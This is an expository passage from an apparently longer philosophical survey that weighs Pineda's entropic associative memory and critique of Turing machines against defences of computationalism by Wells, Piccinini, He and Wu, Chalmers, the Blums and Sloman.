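In the original memory, a cell used by a thousand letters looked the same as a cell used by one. In *Weighted entropic associative memory and phonetic learning*, Pineda and Morales (2022) replaced each mark with a count of how often the cell had been used. Suppose the four marked cells in a column have counts of 5, 1, 1 and 1. The column's entropy is then about 1.55 bits instead of 2, because one value is much more likely than the others. During retrieval, the machine combines these counts with the cue, so values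 used more often have more influence.

In *Imagery in the entropic associative memory*, Pineda and Morales (2023) moved on to pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. They produced chains of associations by using each retrieved picture as the cue for the next. *Entropic associative memory for real world images* (2024) describes the same trade-off between precision and recall. Rivera, Castellanos and Morales (2025) found in *On the multi-objective hyperparameter optimization of the weighted entropic associative memory* that automatically tuned settings consistently did better than the basic ones, especially for speech sounds.

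People also associate things that look nothing alike, such as a face and a name. *Entropic Hetero-Associative Memory* (Morales and Pineda, 2024) extended the system to pairs of objects. But reduction chooses values near those of a cue, and a digit doesn't provide a cue for the letter paired with it. *The missing cue problem in hetero associative memory retrieval* (Morales and Pineda, 2025) tried three solutions, called "random", "sample and test" and "search and test". With all three, the system could retrieve letters from digits and digits from letters. However, "search and test" reintroduces search, and the original memory was attractive partly because it needed none.

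The team presents the system as a model of natural memory as well as a practical tool, and cites the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who argued in 1932 that people reconstruct the past instead of replaying it. The digit and letter experiments don't test the comparison with natural memory, because they measure how well the system handles images and not whether it makes the same mistakes as people.

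One such mistake would make a good test. In 1992 Mark Reinitz and colleagues found that people who had studied a set of faces often claimed to recognise new faces that combined features of the old ones. Pineda's memory system would make this mistake too. But people recognise faces they have seen more often than these combinations, and the original table can't distinguish between the two. If its features correspond to the parts of a face that people mix up, it should make the mistake far more often than people do.

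### Running on an ordinary computer

The team ran all the digit and letter experiments in Python on desktop computers with graphics cards. This is a problem for Pineda's argument that a simulated neural network is just a Turing machine, without real overlap between its concepts, because by that standard his own memory system is a Turing machine too.

Pineda replies that suitable hardware could make the table's overlap real. But he also accepts that special hardware could run neural networks without manipulating symbols, so this doesn't distinguish tables from networks. Besides, patterns stored in a table overlap when they share cells, which they already do on a desktop computer. If that is enough for real overlap, a simulated network has it too, since each of its weights contributes to many memories.

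The randomness raises a similar problem. Pineda doesn't think that ordinary programs escape determinism by using random numbers. If we count the random number as a hidden argument, the program always gives the same output for the same arguments, so it still computes a function. But the same is true of reduction, because the random numbers determine which value it selects in each column.

He tries to avoid the problem by adopting a different convention, on which the machine computes a relation and its choices are truly random. A convention can change how we describe a machine but not how it works. Python's standard random numbers come from a deterministic formula, so if the team used those, each recollection was fixed once the program had its starting number. A device that drew on radioactive decay might be truly random, but we could connect one to any ordinary program.

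### What chance adds to a Turing machine

A probabilistic Turing machine has a table of rules that gives the probability of each possible action for every combination of state and symbol. Pineda accepts that such machines can compute only the functions that ordinary Turing machines can. Suppose a machine tosses a coin three times while answering a yes-or-no question, and is more likely to be right than wrong. The tosses have eight equally likely outcomes. An ordinary Turing machine can run the program once for each outcome and take the majority answer, so if six runs end in "yes", the answer is yes.

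The same method works for any number of tosses, as long as the probabilities are computable. It also works for Pineda's memory, because abstraction and containment involve no chance, and a Turing machine can calculate the probability of every drawing that reduction might return.

Running every possibility can be very slow, so chance might save time even though it doesn't let a machine compute any new functions. In 1950, Turing gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Counting up from 51 finds the answer, 81, on the 31st try, while guessing at random takes about 150 guesses on average. But Turing thought that guessing could be better when a problem has many solutions. Most computer scientists now suspect that random choices never turn an intractable yes-or-no problem into a tractable one, though nobody has proved this.

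Pineda is wrong to say that a probabilistic machine with the highest possible entropy is a non-deterministic Turing machine. A non-deterministic machine is an imaginary device that accepts an input if *any* series of choices would lead it to accept. Given a lock with a six-digit code, it always succeeds, because one of the million codes opens the lock. A machine that picks the digits at random has only a one-in-a-million chance of opening it.

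### Functions without a short rule

Pineda also uses tables to question the Church–Turing thesis. He shows how to number every function that has finitely many arguments and values. With four arguments and seven values, for instance, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 functions, since each argument can have any of the seven values or none. The function with the values 1, 2, 4 and 7 is number 680 in this group, because 1247 in base eight is 679 and we add one.

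He grants that a machine can compute any of these functions by looking up the answer. But he suspects that many of them have no pattern, and so no "non-trivial" algorithm. If so, he says, the thesis would fail in a non-trivial sense.

Most functions with large tables have no pattern. There are far fewer short descriptions than functions, so fewer than one function in a thousand has a description ten or more bits shorter than its number. This does not undermine the thesis, because looking something up is a mechanical procedure. Any clerk can find a number in a telephone directory, although no formula connects the names with the numbers.

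### The computational demon

To challenge the thesis more directly, one needs a function with infinitely many arguments. In his 2025 paper, Pineda imagines a "computational demon" that knows every function and can instantly give its value for any argument. A crowd of little demons assists it, each responsible for one function. Pineda sorts them by the functions they compute:

| Function | What happens to its little demon |
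|---|---|
| Finite | Computes it by a table, an algorithm or some other means |
| Infinite, with an algorithm that always finishes | Computes it, as a Turing machine could |
| Infinite and definable, but with no such algorithm | Computes it by an unknown mode of computing |
| Infinite and impossible to define | Stays locked in a room, because nobody can ask for it |

The third row matters most. Pineda calls one function in this row Ω, and the halting function would be an example. A little demon computes Ω but no Turing machine can, so the thesis is false in this story. Pineda adds that finding a real device that does what the little demon does would refute the thesis in fact.

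The thought experiment shows that the idea of computing such a function isn't contradictory, which Turing's oracle had already shown. The experiment gives no reason to think that a device for Ω could exist, because Pineda supposes a being that can compute everything. We could refute the conservation of energy in the same way, by imagining a demon that makes energy from nothing. Maxwell's demon, a being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, was more informative because physicists could ask how it would gather and store information, whereas Pineda doesn't describe how the little demon for Ω works.

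Even a real device for Ω might leave the 1936 thesis intact, because a sealed box that gave the right answers wouldn't give people a mechanical procedure to follow. The device would, however, refute the stronger claim that no machine can do more than a Turing machine.

In the same paper, Pineda suggests that entropy is related to computability. He thinks that when the demon creates a function by choosing its values at random, the function is very likely to have an algorithm if its entropy is low. This is mistaken for infinite functions. Suppose the demon chooses 0 or 1 for every whole number, with a 99.9% chance of 0 each time. The entropy is only about 0.011 bits per choice, but the result is almost certainly uncomputable, because there are too few algorithms to match more than a negligible share of the possible results. The halting function is also uncomputable, yet its entropy is zero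 because it has exactly one value for each argument. Entropy therefore doesn't measure how far a machine goes beyond Turing's.

### Who interprets the table?

Pineda objected mainly that the Turing machine transforms symbols without interpreting them, but his own memory system doesn't interpret them either. In the digit experiments, the team had to specify that the contents of a table stand for a general concept, such as the digit 7, and that a cue stands for an individual example. The same marks could record the features of shoes, and the machine would handle them the same way. Pineda classes relational-indeterminate computing as artificial, along with the Turing machine, and says that people interpret its results.

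He does suggest that it is closer to natural interpretation. He compares its tables to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The marks on the paper don't determine which animal it is, and what someone sees can depend on the context and change suddenly. Similarly, the marks in a table fit many patterns, and the machine uses a cue to select one.

This is a reasonable model of how context narrows the possibilities, but a system can choose between interpretations without understanding them. A program could toss a coin to decide whether "bank" means the side of a river or a place to keep money, and the toss wouldn't help it understand either meaning. If the program also used the rest of the sentence, its choices would improve, but Searle could follow the same rules in his room without understanding the word. If the right causes and effects are enough for meaning, a robot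 with an ordinary digital memory would do just as well as one with Pineda's.

Pineda says indeterminacy may be necessary for a mind but isn't sufficient. It may not even be necessary, since someone who always says "four" when asked to add two and two seems to understand the question at least as well as someone whose answer varies.

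## The case for keeping the Turing machine

An ordinary computer can compute anything that Pineda's memory system can, and people still have to interpret the system's results, so it gives little reason to replace the Turing machine. Some researchers would keep the machine as it is, for different reasons. The psychologist Andrew Wells thought that cognitive scientists had simply put the tape in the wrong place.

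### The world as the tape

Hilary Putnam imagined sense organs that print reports on a tape inside the head, and Fodor and Newell made similar assumptions. In his 1994 doctoral thesis, *The External Tape Hypothesis*, Wells went back to Turing's example of a clerk working on paper at a desk. He proposed that the brain corresponds to the machine's states and rules, and that the tape is the person's surroundings.

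Suppose someone tells you to walk to the first traffic lights and turn left. You keep walking past side streets and roundabouts, and turn when you reach the lights. A Turing machine does much the same when it moves along its tape until it finds a certain symbol. In both cases, the next action depends on the current state and on what is in front of the walker or the head, and neither you nor the machine needs an inner picture of the whole route.

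Wells also based an argument on neural networks. A network whose connections don't change is a finite automaton, and McCulloch and Pitts gave their networks the power of a Turing machine only by adding a tape. A brain could use its surroundings as a tape by moving the body through them.

This partly answers Pineda's complaint about interpretation. The traffic light on Wells's tape is an actual traffic light, not a symbol for one. But a digit on the clerk's paper still stands for a number, and placing the tape in the environment doesn't explain why.

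Wells himself listed several objections. One is that the world is never blank, and another is that nobody can run it backwards. A third is that a machine has a fixed alphabet, while any number of things can serve as a "3", including a pattern of stones or a vapour trail. He answered the third by saying that a machine can treat complicated symbols as combinations of a few simple ones.

Planning and mental arithmetic are harder for Wells to explain, because someone who adds 17 and 25 with their eyes shut has no paper to serve as the tape. He suggested that people learn to run through sequences of inner states that redescribe their past dealings with the world, and he admitted that this may weaken the most radical version of his view. If those sequences can store and retrieve symbols, they amount to an inner tape. His hypothesis fits sums done in the head much less well than sums done on paper,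 where it is nearly literally true.

### Landmarks as memory cells

The brain's navigation system might provide an internal version of the Turing machine's tape. Many animals use an allocentric map, which records where landmarks are relative to each other rather than to the animal. In *Allocentric Navigation is Computationally Universal*, Piccinini (2026) gave three proofs that an idealised creature with such a map could compute everything a Turing machine can.

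In the first proof, the map has two axes with a movable marker on each, and a marker's distance from the origin stores a number. The creature can move a marker only when standing at it. To add one to a stored 2, it walks two steps out from the origin, pushes the marker one step further and walks back. Including the checks for whether it has reached the marker or the origin, this takes 11 operations, or 4m + 3 for a stored number m. The creature can also subtract one and check for zero. Logicians already knew that two counters with these operations can simulate any Turing machine.

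The second proof uses landmarks along a given path, with labels that the creature can change. To add one to 1011, it would label four landmarks 1, 0, 1 and 1 and follow the adding machine's table, walking wherever the head would have moved. The third proof replaces the given path with two rows of landmarks of four types. The creature knows which way to go from each type, so it heads north, east, south and east again, tracing a zigzag that works as a tape. It could do all this in its imagination.

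Piccinini calls the bare mathematics unsurprising and doesn't claim that any animal has an unlimited map with perfectly reliable labels. His proofs refute his opponents' view that only language-like symbols could give a brain enough computing power for human thought. But they don't explain why human thought is systematic, because a creature with a writable map could run either a systematic program or an unsystematic one.

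### Rules that work at any length

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) makes a related proposal about how people learn a rule from short examples and then apply it to long ones. It compares two ways of learning to repeat a string backwards. One learner stores each symbol under its position. If the training strings had at most 40 symbols, its training doesn't determine what it should do with position 41.

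The other learner moves a counter up one step for each symbol it receives and down one step for each symbol it outputs. It never reads the number on the counter, and only retrieves the symbol it received the last time the counter was at its current position. With the string ABC, it records A at 1, B at 2 and C at 3, then retrieves C at 3, B at 2 and A at 1. A string of two symbols already presents this learner with every kind of situation it meets in a string of 500.

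He and Wu call a position a "coordinate" and a match between two readings a "coincidence". They prove that finite training can determine the rule for a learner that responds only to coincidences, while a learner that responds to coordinates can fit all its training and still make errors later. Turing machines resemble the first kind of learner because their rules depend on the state and the symbol under the head, but never on the head's location. This is why one small table can add one to a number whether it has four digits or four million.

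A finite counter has to repeat eventually, so He and Wu build theirs from rings. Rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions have only 28 positions in total, but when they advance together they take 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 steps to return to the same combination. He and Wu identify the rings with grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, and the coincidence detectors with place cells, which fire at particular places. A controller, which they locate in the prefrontal cortex, moves the rings without sensing where they are. With unlimited counters, this machine can simulate, step for step, any Turing machine with several tapes that reads one input symbol per step. The counter gives the head's position, and the latest record made there is the symbol on the tape.

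They tested a simulated version on fifteen tasks, such as reversing or duplicating a string and adding binary numbers. They trained it on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested it on 32 random strings of each length from 41 to 500. For comparison, they trained transformers on the same data, along with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. In the table, a run fits if it scored at least 99% on new strings of 31 to 40 symbols, and it extrapolates if it averaged at least 99% on the strings of 41 to 500 symbols.

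| System | Runs that fit | Of those, runs that extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| He and Wu's machine | 30 | 27 |
| LSTMs | 19 | 12 |
| Transformers | 19 | 0 |

The LSTMs extrapolated only on tasks that need a fixed number of states and no further memory. The machine built by He and Wu solved nine tasks. On five of these, including reversal and binary addition, the best published scores for LSTMs and transformers range from 64.5% to 95.1%. The machine trained on strings of at most five symbols and, once larger rings were put in, reversed a string of a million symbols without a mistake. It did not learn to multiply, take square roots or evaluate arithmetic with brackets.

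The comparison gives the new machine an advantage, because He and Wu built in its memory and trained only the controller. The transformers had only five layers and answered without writing out intermediate steps. Earlier networks with a stack or a tape also extrapolated on the five tasks. So the right kind of memory makes general rules much easier to learn, but we can't infer from this whether brains have that kind of memory.

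He and Wu also overestimate people when they assume that a child who can add small numbers can add numbers of any length. The schoolchildren who always took the smaller digit from the larger had a rule that works until a subtraction requires borrowing. The machine made the same sort of mistake. When trained on binary sums of up to ten symbols, it learned a rule that gave the right answers for those sums but failed on longer ones. Training it on sums of up to twenty symbols nearly eliminated the problem.

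The theory makes risky predictions about brains. Exact memory for a sequence should fail where the combined position of the grid cells repeats. He and Wu say their identification of the parts would be wrong if place cells replayed a journey while that position stayed the same.

### How little universality shows

Those predictions are worth more than proofs of universality, which are easy to come by. Isomura (2024), in *Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence*, showed that model neural networks can implement Turing machines by using fast-changing connections as the tape, and trained one to add 16-digit binary numbers. But systems that nobody thinks are good models of the mind can also simulate any Turing machine. Examples include Rule 110, in which each cell in a row switches on or off according to its own state and its two neighbours' states, and the card game *Magic: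 The Gathering*.

A universal machine can run any program, so we can't predict from universality alone that 52 − 17 will be harder for a child than 57 − 12, or how long either will take. The proofs of universality also leave out how much time and memory a computation needs. Piccinini's creature with two markers can compute everything a Turing machine can only if it stores the number n as 2ⁿ. To store 100, it would have to push a marker about 10³⁰ steps from the origin, which at one metre per step is over a thousand times the width of the observable universe.

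Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, we would still have to learn what it does compute from people's mistakes, their reaction times and the effects of brain damage. A general argument for computationalism therefore has to rest on something other than the brain's computing power.

### Minds as patterns of causes

David Chalmers (2012) bases his defence on organisation in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993. On his account of implementation, a computation describes a pattern of causes among a system's parts. If having a mind depends only on such a pattern, anything that carries out the right computation has a mind.

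Most properties depend on more than a system's internal organisation. An aeroplane on the ground can keep the same organisation, but it isn't flying, and a metal stomach with the right organisation wouldn't digest food. Chalmers thinks that beliefs and learning are different because we define them by what causes them and what they cause. Two systems with the same organisation will therefore share such mental states, except those, such as knowledge, that also depend on the outside world.

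He answers Searle in the same way. A program is a set of formal rules, but a running program is a physical process in which voltages change other voltages, much as neurons affect each other. If brains get their meanings from causes, computers can too. Pineda's first premise, that a Turing machine can't interpret, would then be true of the table of rules but false of some machines that run it.

Chalmers calls his view "minimal computationalism" and says that it is compatible with neural networks and dynamical models. He doesn't think the brain has a head and a tape. His view would be false if thinking depended on uncomputable physics, on infinitely precise quantities or on something non-physical. Since it rules out so little, psychologists can learn very little from it about how people think. Someone could accept all of it and still agree with Pineda that a tape is a bad model of human memory.

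### Replacing neurons one at a time

Experience is the difficult case for Chalmers, since we don't define a pain or a colour by what it does. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, offered a thought experiment, which runs:

1. Suppose that a robot with silicon chips has exactly the same organisation as you but no experience.
2. Surgeons could turn you into this robot by replacing your neurons one at a time, each with a chip that does the same job.
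3. Your organisation would stay the same throughout, so you would go on saying and judging the same things.
4. Your experience would have to vanish suddenly at some point or fade away gradually.
5. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and no known law of nature has such a jump in it.
6. If it faded, someone halfway through would watch a basketball game, see a murky pink and sincerely report bright red, although nothing was wrong with their reasoning.
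7. Rational people are not so completely wrong about their own experience.
8. So the robot has experience after all.

This argument leaves open whether the robot's experience is the same as yours. Suppose it sees blue where you see red. Then two stages in the series must differ in at most a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the chips for that tenth beside the neurons, with a switch between them. Flicking the switch back and forth would change the colours you see, but you would notice nothing, because your judgements would stay the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading. He offers both arguments as reasons to find his view plausible, not as proofs.

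Searle imagined the patient going blind and trying to cry out while a voice they can't control says "I see a red object". Chalmers replies that this panic would have to happen somewhere. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and the chips are doing exactly what the neurons they replaced did, so the new thought has nowhere to occur.

Other critics attack step 7. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, sees nothing absurd in the idea that introspection could miss a real change in experience. Chalmers accepts that some blind patients sincerely deny their blindness, but says their reasoning is damaged, whereas the person in his example reasons as well as anyone. Ned Block objects that this begs the question. If someone's introspection gets everything wrong, we might well say it is malfunctioning, even if its organisation is normal.

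Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, rejects step 4. Suppose an experience is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, and the pattern counts as an experience only if it occurs in a brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear whether the thing in the skull is still a brain. For people midway between all neurons and all chips, there would be no fact about whether they had the original vivid experience. They would have no other experience, so none of them would be seeing murky pink. There would also be no definite last moment of experience, just as there is no single grain whose removal stops a heap from being a heap.

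Mogensen's reply is consistent, so the thought experiment can't refute someone who already thinks that experience needs living tissue. But the reply implies that some people would complain of a headache when it is neither true nor false that anything hurts. That seems nearly as strange as mistaking pink for red.

Step 2 may fail too. Mogensen cites Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith, who doubt that silicon could do everything a neuron does. The nitric oxide that Seth describes is one reason for doubt. Chalmers accepts that his principle covers only systems with the same organisation, so the principle could be true even if no chip ever had that organisation.

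Chalmers extends the argument from chips to programs by replacing the neurons with tiny demons. The demons then merge, one pair at a time, until a single demon keeps track of everything with marks on paper. This is Searle's Chinese room, and Chalmers concludes that the whole system would have experiences, although the demon wouldn't share them. Anyone who finds that conclusion incredible could treat it as a reason to doubt the earlier steps.

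### The Conscious Turing Machine

The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum have described a way of organising a machine that they think would make it conscious. Their Conscious Turing Machine, presented in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, builds on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. Baars compared consciousness to a theatre in which a large audience in the dark watches a small lit stage.

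In the Blums' machine, the audience is a long-term memory of perhaps ten million processors, each with its own speciality, such as recognising faces or predicting the weather. The stage is a short-term memory that holds one small "chunk" of information. At every tick of a clock, each processor submits a chunk containing a brief message and a weight. The size of the weight is the importance the processor assigns to the message, and its sign shows whether the news is good or bad.

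The chunks compete in a knockout tournament, where each chunk's chance of winning a match is proportional to its intensity. Suppose that four chunks have intensities of 5, 3, 1 and 1. The first beats the second with probability 5/8. The winner carries forward the pair's combined intensity, 8, and meets the winner of the other pair, which carries 2. The first chunk therefore wins the tournament with probability 5/8 × 8/10, or one half. This is its share of the total intensity, so its place in the draw makes no difference.

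The machine then broadcasts the winning chunk to every processor at once. Processors that prove useful to each other form direct links and can then communicate without going through the stage, much as riding a bicycle stops needing attention with practice. Other processors maintain a model of the world, in which they label some things as parts of the machine itself.

The Blums define conscious awareness as all the processors receiving the broadcast. They attribute the *feeling* of being conscious to the machine's whole design, including its self-model, its constant predictions and an inner language that combines words, images and sensations. They offer the machine as a simple model of consciousness, not of the brain. In 2024 they argued that conscious AI is inevitable.

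Critics can accept every detail of the machine and still deny that it feels anything. In Ned Block's terms, a broadcast makes information available for reasoning and speech, which may not be the same as experiencing it. Supporters of Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory hold that experience depends on a machine's physical wiring, and that ordinary computers have almost no experience, whatever program they run. Lerchner would say that the machine only simulates awareness.

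There is also some evidence against workspace theories of the brain. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group that included supporters of rival theories, reported tests on 256 people. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, but the researchers mostly failed to find the second burst. Predictions of integrated information theory failed too.

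Despite its name, the Blums' Conscious Turing Machine does little to support the original Turing machine as a model of mind. An ordinary Turing machine could calculate everything it does, but the Blums say that its architecture matters rather than its computing power. Their position is close to Chalmers's, and they need an argument like his to show that a system with this architecture would have experiences.

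### Whether the machine ever mattered

The philosopher Aaron Sloman thought the debate gave the Turing machine too much importance. In *The Irrelevance of Turing Machines to AI* (2002), he traced computers to two older kinds of device. Some, such as Jacquard looms that wove patterns from punched cards, controlled physical processes, and others, such as mechanical calculators, worked on abstract things like numbers. Engineers eventually combined the two, and Sloman argued that they would have done so, and AI would have followed, even if nobody had ever thought of a Turing machine.

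In his view, AI researchers need machines that can change many parts of their own state, act on conditions, run several processes at once, respond to interruptions and monitor themselves. An unlimited tape does not help with any of this. The limits that logicians have proved for Turing machines therefore do not threaten AI or cognitive science, because neither field was built on Turing machines.

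Sloman is probably right about the engineering. He is less convincing about cognitive science, since Putnam took his idea of a mental state from the Turing machine's table, and Newell relied on universality to argue that symbol systems could be intelligent. A Turing machine's limits also apply to digital computers, whatever their history. Those limits would be a problem for computationalism if people exceeded them, but there is no evidence that they do.

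If brains turned out to do something that digital computers can't, Sloman would tell researchers to build a different kind of machine, which is roughly Pineda's second choice. Sloman later took this possibility seriously, suggesting that chemical processes in the brain, which mix continuous and discrete changes, might explain how ancient mathematicians discovered geometry.
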